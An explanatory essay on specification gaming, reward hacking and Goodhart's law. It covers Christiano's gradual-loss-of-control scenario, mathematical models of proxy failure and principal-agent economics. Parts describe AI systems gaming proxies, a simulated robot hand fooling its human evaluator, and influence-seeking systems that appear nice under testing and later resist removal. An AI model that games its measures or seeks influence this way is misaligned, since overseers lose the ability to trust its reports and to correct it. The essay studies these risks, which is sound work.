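# Specification gaming and gradual loss of control in "get what you measure" scenarios

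## The scenario and the five claims it rests on

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task but misses its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies someone else's homework and gets the right answers without learning anything. AI systems do this too, often in ways their designers never thought of.

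Most known cases of specification gaming are small. They matter to the debate about AI and the long-term future largely because of a scenario that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published in March 2019 in *What failure looks like*. In the first half of the scenario, which he called "going out with a whimper," people hand more and more of society's work to AI systems that pursue measurable proxies for what people want. The proxies diverge from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. Christiano (2019) thought this kind of failure was more likely than the familiar picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise.

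### The boat in the lagoon

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Most people who play CoastRunners want to finish the race fast and ahead of the other boats. That is the intended goal, meaning what the people who set a task want, whether or not they can measure it. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would have raced well, and they used the score as the reward. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal.

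The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

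The learning algorithm had worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, included the boat in a collection of about 60 such cases and traced the fault to reward shaping, which means giving small rewards on the way to a distant goal so that a program has something to learn from. Shaping does no harm if the rewards cancel out over a round trip, so that a boat loses as much for moving back as it gains for moving forward. But the targets in the lagoon gave the boat more reward on every lap.

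One remedy is to let a person judge the result, but the person's rating can become a new proxy. In a 2017 experiment that Christiano led, a simulated robot hand earned a reward when a human evaluator thought it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator.

Those cases are old, but developers still train AI systems on proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some current examples, including user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code. Specification gaming is often called reward hacking when the proxy is a training reward. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart in the 1970s, is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

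### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Christiano's scenario begins with someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or they can build a good model of how Bob behaves and use it to search for whatever would get him to vote for her. Both methods are powerful for any goal whose results appear soon and are easy to observe.

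Now suppose someone wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error can't do this, because the outcome arrives years later and nothing measured at the end of the conversation can show whether the advice was good. The helper has to understand why the advice would turn out well. Data still helps, but the helper needs that same understanding to know what to learn from it.

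Christiano gives five pairs of goals with this shape.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Cutting reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Growing wealth on paper | Growing real control over resources |

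People already find the goals in the left-hand column easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the difference, because it lets them try an enormous number of strategies and search vast spaces of possible actions. Researchers call the intensity of this search optimisation pressure. Nothing comparable speeds up progress on the goals in the right-hand column. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want strongly influence where society goes. As reasoning honed by trial and error improves, their own reasoning has less influence by comparison, and eventually optimisation for easily measured goals determines society's direction.

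Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, challenged this step in an exchange with Christiano in the comments on Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). He argued that a system with a detailed understanding of the world does not need trial and error. Developers would train it on short tasks and then let it apply its reasoning to long ones, so Ngo questioned why it should keep any bias towards what is easy to measure.

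Christiano agreed that this was the key point and that he had glossed over it. He answered that developers are the ones doing the trial and error, because they do not understand what a system is doing inside and so choose among systems by their measured results. A system that has learned to raise some score over 100 days may well go on to plan over 10,000 days, but it could still be planning to raise the score. Generalising from short horizons to long ones does not guarantee the harder generalisation from what can be measured to what can't. He called the matter a wide-open empirical question and said he thought techniques for the harder kind would most likely succeed; the 2019 post describes what happens if they fail.

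Ngo also doubted that organisations which chase easy measures outcompete others. He pointed out that a company that optimises for revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that optimises for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that long-run survival and profit are also easy to measure, and that firms achieve them by pursuing short-term survival and profit. His reply holds for the firm's own interests, but the argument rests mainly on the gap between those interests and its customers', since a firm can prosper for decades on a measure that serves its customers badly. Ngo found the worry more serious for organisations whose success depends on politicians who look only at easily measured results.

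His other complaint was that someone could have written much the same post a few centuries ago about human muscle being replaced by machines. Christiano's answer to this seems right, at least as a reply to the analogy. He saw no plausible way for physical power to serve some long-term goals and not others, but thought automated reasoning might serve measurable goals much better than the rest.

### Where the proxies come apart

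Christiano expects people to try to harness all this by building proxies for what they care about, and he describes how four of them go wrong. Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, until most of the profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these increasingly profitable companies sometimes try to use the money to affect the world, but they end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, eventually because people have lost the ability to perceive the problems and are told convincing stories about where the world is going.

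Anyone who looked at the screen could see that the boat was on fire and going nowhere, but in the cases of the investors, the police and the legislators, the gaming damages the tools people would use to notice it. Christiano says little about how fast this would happen or what exactly would make each institution fail, and readers of the post have complained that it has too little concrete detail.

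People notice the gaming, improve the proxy and ban the worst abuses. Christiano expects this cycle of correction to work at first. Then the system becomes too complex for people to repair directly by reasoning. They have to find repairs by trial and error, which requires scoring them, and the score is another easily measured objective. Later still, millions of optimisers with simple goals oppose large attempts at a fix.

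There may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public has a vague sense that they have, and populist movements push for reform, but their efforts are poorly directed. A state that seriously slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites are sincerely unsure whether things are going well or badly. People are in fact getting richer, though the system also optimises for looking prosperous. In the short run, the forces that take control away from people resemble corporate lobbying or employees who put their own interests before their employer's, and one can argue in good faith that the AI systems' purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

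According to a comment titled *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"*, Christiano has equally capable systems in mind in both halves of the post. Those in the first half understand the world and make plans to get high scores. The commenter admits to having misread them as simple metric-chasers, something like a social media feed, which is an easy mistake to make.

### The bang

The second half concerns influence-seeking, behaviour that serves to gain or keep power over what happens, whatever task was set. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking policy would score well, because performing well is a sensible way to gain influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce one. He is worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is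 a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training works by gradual changes, so developers may get a roughly well-behaved system before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to improve a policy's score. Influence-seeking systems are hard to weed out, because testing whether a system seems nice rewards them for seeming nice. They make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. After that, they have less reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and people are left with powerful systems they cannot get rid of. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang."

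Both halves assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Influence-seekers emerge in the same economy where proxies are failing, and if they become entrenched they can turn its slow decline into a rapid and much worse loss of control. Christiano sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. An automated company that takes the money and runs could be either. In his exchange with Ngo, he said that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II, and that he expected reality to be a mix of the two, in which the slow decline might well end abruptly.

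One of his remarks about Part II applies equally to correction in Part I. Society may not respond until it gets a warning shot, a harmful but recoverable incident that shows the danger clearly. If people are good at catching small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to learn from.

### Five claims

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, condensed Part I into five steps, from the present advantage of easy goals to a future in which people cannot regain their influence. The last step combines several claims that could be true or false independently. If we separate them, Part I makes the following claims.

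1. *Pressure on a proxy separates it from the goal.* The boat shows that this can happen. Mathematical models can work out for which kinds of faulty measure it has to happen, and how soon. Experiments can show it wherever researchers have a second and better measure to hold against the proxy. That is also their limit. Christiano worries most about goals for which no better measure exists, so the experimental results have to carry over from cases that are easier by construction.

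2. *More capable systems widen the gap.* Krakovna and colleagues gave the reasoning in 2020. If a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer meant, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to the intention. To test this, researchers can keep the same faulty measure and vary the ability of the system or the length of its training. Rogero found that the gaming has become more sophisticated as models have improved, with mixed results on whether better models do it more often. Those are separate quantities. Rarer gaming that does more damage each time would still bear the claim out.

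3. *Correction falls behind.* This compares two speeds, so one failed repair settles very little. The useful evidence is how long gaming goes unnoticed, whether a repaired measure holds up under fresh pressure, and what the repairs cost. Companies and public bodies that run on targets have left a long record of the same contest among humans. Rogero reports broad agreement that tests which are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking, and also that no known remedy is robust to fast-growing capabilities. Christiano's story predicts both. So does a duller story in which people keep patching indefinitely and more or less keep up.

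4. *The loss of influence becomes permanent.* Nobody goes extinct in Part I. As Clarke points out, it therefore amounts to an existential catastrophe only if there is lock-in, a state in which people can no longer take back the influence they have lost, and the original post is unclear about why that should follow. (Clarke offers five mechanisms, from short-term competition to resistance by the AI systems themselves.) Ngo had the same doubt. Why couldn't people go on working on alignment and swap in better systems later? Christiano answered that they could go on working and go on failing, above all if serious money arrives only when change is already too fast to keep up with. No experiment can run a society to the end to find out. What remains is history, in particular cases where a people lost control of its own affairs, along with studies of how far institutions come to depend on systems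 they cannot switch off, and scenario analysis. This is the claim with the least direct evidence available to it.

5. *The process is slow and ambiguous while it happens.* The slowness depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Pace (2020), in *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, gives the condition the story assumes: the world economy does not double within one year before it has first doubled within four. Christiano himself wrote that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotype, with the same basic problems playing out inside one AI lab. Measured progress and expert forecasts bear on this, and his own forecast has become much shorter. In November 2026, as Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and in an interview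 with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. The ambiguity is harder to test than the speed. Rising incomes and falling complaints are what this failure would look like, and they are also what success would look like. Telling the two apart takes a check that does not run through the measure itself, such as a survey that asks people about crimes they never reported to the police.

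## Statistical models of selecting on an imperfect measure

The boat in the lagoon shows that a proxy can diverge from its goal, but one case doesn't show how much optimisation pressure that takes or which measures would stay reliable under it. Statistical models reduce the problem to choosing from a pool of candidates, which could be job applicants, chatbot answers or whole trained systems. Each candidate has a hidden true value and a visible score, and someone picks the candidate with the highest score. Optimisation pressure is the size of the pool, or how small a share of it is selected.

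### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a measure can break its link with the goal.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in the score. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets some tall people who can't play.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits.
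- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher changes a pupil's grades, and the pupil learns nothing.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, while causal failures require someone to intervene and adversarial failures require a second agent. The models in this section deal mainly with selection. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once the search leaves the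 typical range.

### Normal errors

Let M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. Assume that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. We want to estimate G for a candidate that scores m.

The two parts, G and ξ, have the same distribution, so they have the same expected value given their sum. These expected values must add up to m, so E[G | M = m] = m/2. If the variances differ, the fraction 1/2 is replaced by the goal's share of the total variance, Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

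A candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. A buyer who knows about the noise can halve every score to correct for it, but will still pick the same candidate, because halving doesn't change the ranking. Selecting from a larger pool keeps raising the average true value of the top scorer, even as the gap between score and value grows. If the goal has a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 10 candidates has an average true value of about 1.1, and the top scorer among 10,000 about 2.7.

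In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse the same case by calculating the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring fraction α of candidates. Let ε be the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. As α shrinks, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly, roughly as 1 / (ε√(2 ln(1/α))). By their rule of thumb, if ε is 0.1, selection stays informative until it keeps fewer than about one candidate in 5 × 10²¹.

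### One exploit in a thousand

The result is very different if one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit with a score of 10 and a true value of 0. Every other candidate's score equals its true value, which comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Someone draws n candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

The chance that the pool contains no exploit is 0.999ⁿ. In that case the winner is the largest of n normal draws, whose average, eₙ, is a standard tabulated number. Otherwise an exploit wins, since an ordinary candidate has less than one chance in 10²³ of scoring above 10. So:

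average true value = 0.999ⁿ × eₙ

average score = 0.999ⁿ × eₙ + (1 − 0.999ⁿ) × 10

For 1,000 candidates, 0.999ⁿ is 0.368 and eₙ is 3.24, so the average true value is 0.368 × 3.24, or about 1.2. The exploits add 0.632 × 10, or about 6.3, to the average score, bringing it to about 7.5.

| Candidates | Chance of no exploit | Average best ordinary candidate (eₙ) | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
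|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.54 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 2.51 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.24 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 3.85 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The score keeps rising down the table, but the true value peaks at about 130 candidates and then falls back to zero, which is what a randomly picked candidate would give. Ordinary checks would probably miss this. The correlation between score and true value is about 0.95 across the whole population, and a tester who examines 100 random candidates has a 90 percent chance of finding no exploit and concluding that the measure is perfect.

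### When the error has the heavier tail

The exploit matters because its error is much larger than the spread of true values. How often such extreme values occur depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how fast the probability shrinks as values get more extreme. A tail is heavy if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws, in which each doubling of a value cuts the chance of exceeding it by the same factor, have heavy tails.

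El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the goal and the error independent and vary the tails of the distributions. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between the measure and the goal falls to about zero among top scorers, making further selection useless, and strong when that correlation turns negative, making further selection harmful.

The true value is assumed to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential, which is the borderline between light and heavy tails, the average true value of the selected candidates rises with selection and then levels off. This happens because exponential distributions are memoryless, so once the bar is high enough, the amount by which a candidate clears it carries no information about its true value. If the error follows a power law, the average true value rises, then drops sharply and ends at the average for unselected candidates.

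The drop occurs because, when errors follow a power law, a candidate that needs a larger error to pass tends to overshoot the bar by more. Suppose the error's density falls with the fourth power of its size and the bar is 10. A candidate with true value 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and if it passes, its error averages 13.5 and its score 14.5. A candidate with true value 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its score averages 15. Among candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

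When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, because a very high score almost always means a very high true value. If the error does, the correlation turns negative, though this can take a great deal of selection. In one plotted case, where the error is 1/256 the size of the goal, the negative correlation appears only at around the top one in four million.

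They derive a warning from the results for a bounded goal about how selective anyone can safely be, but it is too gloomy as a general rule. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it can be counterproductive to take fewer than the top 49 percent, and taking the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule would forbid selecting beyond the top third in the exploit example, where the best policy is to take the top one of about 130. The four-million case breaks the rule by a far wider margin. Still, correlation in the general population is poor evidence about what happens among those selected.

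El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings gives real errors heavy tails, and they illustrate this with a toy recommender system. A designer picks one of 100,000 settings using a measure that underestimates how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting with the best measured score, 61,099, scores 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting scores 56,539. The simulation is not compelling evidence about practice, as they acknowledge, but it shows that a plausible mistake in one parameter can lead to a very bad choice.

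### A penalty for straying from the original model

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second model whose predictions of human ratings serve as the reward. They know that the reward model makes errors, so they subtract a penalty for straying from the original chatbot. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty cannot be relied on when the reward has a heavy tail.

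The proof constructs a new model that raises the average reward despite the penalty. The original model has a tiny probability q of producing an output with a reward above some very high level t. The new model produces these outputs with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the original. Each has a reward of at least t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. The penalty is roughly (c/t) × ln((c/t)/q). With an exponential tail, ln(1/q) grows in proportion to t, so the penalty doesn't shrink to zero as t rises. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty does approach zero.

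Suppose q is 1/t³ and c is 10. At t = 1,000, the new model produces the extreme outputs once in 100 times, and the penalty is less than 0.2. At t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 times, and the penalty is about 0.0003, for at least as large a gain in reward. If the tail were exponential, with q = e⁻ᵗ, the penalty would be about 10 in both cases. With the heavy tail, the new model has a high average reward but matches the original in nearly everything a user would see. If the extra reward is all error, the new model's true value is no better than the original's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

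The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that whether it does depends on the dynamics of training, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. The same division between heavy and light tails holds, under slightly stronger assumptions, when there is no penalty and someone accepts any output that scores above a threshold.

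They then examined two open reward models. On 16,000 ordinary chatbot outputs, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high reward, and found that using the best string 1 percent of the time would incur a penalty of 13.35 and raise the reward by less than 0.03. This result is far from catastrophic, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

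Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but heavy tails appeared when they trained a model to attack a reward model directly with arbitrary strings. They propose a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in any output's probability more heavily, and they prove that it keeps the measured reward within bounds where KL does not. Their bound applies only to the measured reward, so it doesn't guarantee that any of that reward reflects real quality.

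They also show that picking the best of n outputs is safer than KL-penalised training in one respect. It can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, so the measured reward grows only as a power of log n. This limit gives little protection in the exploit example, where a thousandfold increase in probability is enough to make the exploit certain.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the reward tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. This need not contradict the earlier findings, because the paper uses rewards on a bounded scale, where "heavy" means that many answers score near the maximum. The result gives reason to doubt that one setting suits every prompt, but it is little evidence about whether very large errors occur far out in the tail.

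### Errors that depend on the goal

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true quality fell as optimisation continued. Yet if reward models have light-tailed errors, the favourable theorem ought to apply and more optimisation ought to help. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, because whatever earns an undeserved reward also tends to make an answer worse.

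The exploit example, in which every exploit is worth exactly 0, shows how much this matters. Suppose instead that an exploit adds 10 points to the score of a candidate whose true value is an ordinary normal draw. A large pool contains several exploits, and the highest-scoring one wins. The winner's average true value still dips to about 0.9 at 3,000 candidates, but it recovers to 1.5 at 10,000 and keeps rising. If every exploit were worth −5, the average would fall towards −5. The three versions differ only in the true value of exploits, which are equally common and score about 10 in each.

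Even when errors have light tails, selection can fail if the error depends on the true value in certain ways. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal and the measure is exact, except for middling candidates with true values between −1 and 1, whose scores include a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value. As the selection threshold rises, nearly everyone above it is a middling candidate with a large positive error, so the average true value of those selected stays below 1 however high the threshold.

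*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The expected true value of candidates scoring above a high bar m is about m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), which reduces to the familiar m/2 when the variances are equal and the covariance is zero. The paper calls this case benign because the expected true value keeps rising with the bar, even though the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers goes to zero. The proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive coefficient. More generally, the coefficient has the same sign as the overall correlation between measure and goal. A jointly normal measure that starts out useful therefore can't turn harmful, so normal models are poorly suited to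 studying the reversals that Christiano describes.

The second case has an exponential goal and a power-law error, linked so that large errors go with low true values. The expected true value falls to zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where b is now how quickly the error's tail thins out. A lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so once errors depend on the goal, the weight of the tail is no longer a guide to how much true value will be lost.

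The two papers define "strong" differently. In the 2025 paper, it means that the goal falls to its minimum, and a goal that only stays short of its maximum counts as weak. The bounded goal with an independent power-law error, which falls back to the unselected average, is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. Neither label identifies the worst case, in which the goal falls without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built an example of this with dependent errors, where the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, although the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value.

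It is therefore hard to predict when optimisation will start to do harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or the point at which harm begins. They conclude that the strong version of Goodhart's law is a plausible default and that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation. The argument about what can be known seems right for goals that have no better measure to check against. The conclusion about the default goes further than the mathematics, because the unknown tail could be light. Their case for a heavy tail rests on the informal point that a proxy leaves many things unconstrained.

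### Agents and repairs

The models support a weak and a strong version of claim 1, that pressure on a proxy separates it from the goal. In the weak version, any noisy measure with independent errors overstates the value of the selected candidates, usually by more as selection gets stricter. In the strong version, the true value stalls or falls, which requires the error either to have a heavier tail than the goal or to be concentrated among low-value candidates. Christiano's scenario depends on the strong version, because a society whose proxies only exaggerated its progress would still be making progress.

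In these models, neither people nor AI systems change their behavior in response to the measure. The share of exploits stays at one in 1,000 however much anyone would gain by producing more. In practice, a system in training that stumbles on an exploit will produce it more often, and people who know the selection rule can produce exploits deliberately. Theorems about which measures can be hacked at all are instead based on an agent that chooses among ways of behaving.

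The model also assumes that nobody repairs the measure. A developer who inspected the winners from pools of 1,000 would find an exploit in 63 percent of them and could then repair the measure. If a repair removed nine in ten exploits, the average true value of the winner among 1,000 candidates would rise from 1.2 to 2.9. But if the developer then searched through 10,000 candidates, it would fall to 1.4, close to its value before the repair. Making exploits ten times rarer offsets a search about ten times as large, so repairs keep up only if exploits become rarer at least as fast as the search grows.

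## Models of agents who choose how to meet a target

Economists have long studied people who change what they do in response to a measure. In their terms, a principal delegates a task to an agent and can observe only part of what the agent does. The principal might be a homeowner who hires a builder or a company that trains a chatbot. Unlike models of selection from a fixed pool, the models below let the agent pick whatever behaviour earns the most under the principal's rule, so its behaviour changes when the rule does.

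### Paying for a measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by test scores would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The usual models of incentives had only one task, so they could not represent the opponents' argument.

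In the two-task version, pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. The agent has limited energy, so putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into the other. The agent also enjoys work up to a point, so it does some of both tasks even without a bonus.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends four hours a week teaching tested skills and four encouraging curiosity. A bonus of 3 for each hour on tested skills leads her to spend eight hours on those and two on curiosity. She gives up one hour on curiosity for every two she adds on tested skills. If an hour on tested skills is worth 1 to the school, whether the bonus is a good idea depends on how much an hour on curiosity is worth.

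| Value of an hour of curiosity | Value of her week on a fixed salary | Value of her week with a bonus of 3 | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | −0.5 |

For an agent who is indifferent to risk, the formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom derive comes down to

best bonus = b₁ − k × b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and the unmeasured task, and k is the time lost on the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one (here 0.5). In the first row, a bonus of 3 raises the value of her teaching but is still too large, because the school has to compensate her for a longer and more tiring week. In the third row, the school would do best to charge her for teaching to the test. If the scores are noisy and she dislikes risk, the best bonus moves closer to zero.

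In this example, the bonus can leave the school worse off even though the measure records exactly how long she spends on tested skills.

The result is starker in a model of home renovation, where a builder divides his attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and courtesy, detail and advice, which the owner can't. If the builder earns a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides a normal day's attention, so he follows the owner's wishes. But with even a small bonus for punctuality, he earns more by spending all his attention on finishing on time, so he neglects the rest. If the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured things, the owner does best to pay no bonus.

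Weak incentives are common inside firms. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while the managers of very similar company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee has a reason to look after the outlet because he owns it and profits from its long-run value, but a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect it. They also recommend splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

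Organisations therefore don't always push as hard as they can on whatever they can measure. But the principal in this model knows how much the unmeasured task matters and bears the loss when the agent neglects it, as a restaurant chain does when a manager ruins its reputation. A company has much less reason to hold back if its customers bear the loss, as in several of Christiano's examples. The fixed wage also works only if the agent will do some good work without extra pay. A reinforcement learning algorithm can't learn anything from a constant reward. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to train a model only lightly on the proxy and rely on the habits it already has, which helps only if those habits are good.

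### Goals that share resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) replace the employee, who gets tired, with a robot that keeps optimising. A person values several attributes of the world, which all draw on the same limited resources, but the robot's proxy covers only some of them. The robot takes resources from the other attributes only because it can use those resources to raise the proxy.

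Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system raises revenue and engagement together.

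| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide. Raising revenue and engagement from 1 to 3 lowers diversity and well-being by only 0.6 each. By the last row, a gain of 0.07 comes with a loss of a full point.

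Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, this happens with every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation, and that value eventually falls below any given level. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, usually because of diminishing returns. If two goods always traded one for one, shifting resources between them would do no harm. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

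One remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in total value. In practice, this means telling the robot to avoid affecting the many things that nobody has listed, which is difficult for the same reason that the proxy was incomplete.

Another approach is to revise the proxy as the world changes. Economists call the equivalent in contracts planned renegotiation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that the parties knowingly sign an incomplete contract and expect to revise it when they know more. With the robot, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and puts the attributes that matter most at the margin into the proxy. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally and the person should stop. If the person doesn't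 check again until revenue and engagement have reached 7, total value will be back where it began.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The robot must not waste resources, because a wasteful one could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in clicks, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly enough between reviews, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to revise the proxy. These conditions make Christiano's worry about correction precise. The hardest one to meet may be that the person must be able to see how all the attributes are doing, including those left out of the proxy. For example, nobody can see whether Bob's vote will help create the society he wants.

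### Hackable pairs

Assuming diminishing returns and shared resources limits a model to a particular kind of world. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy could be safe in any world, meaning that improving it never makes the true result worse.

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In other words, the two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders.

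Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with respect to the true reward, because the robot can never score higher on the proxy by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. Counting the rooms cleaned is safe if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

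The safe cases disappear once the robot can follow a stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses actions with fixed probabilities. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, a policy that cleans the attic on 60 percent of days and does nothing else has a score of 0.6 and a true value of 0.6. Another policy, which cleans the attic on 50 percent of days and the kitchen every day, has a score of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. The first policy now scores higher even though its true value is lower. Because probabilities can change by any amount, a policy can score slightly higher on the proxy despite a large loss of something the proxy omits.

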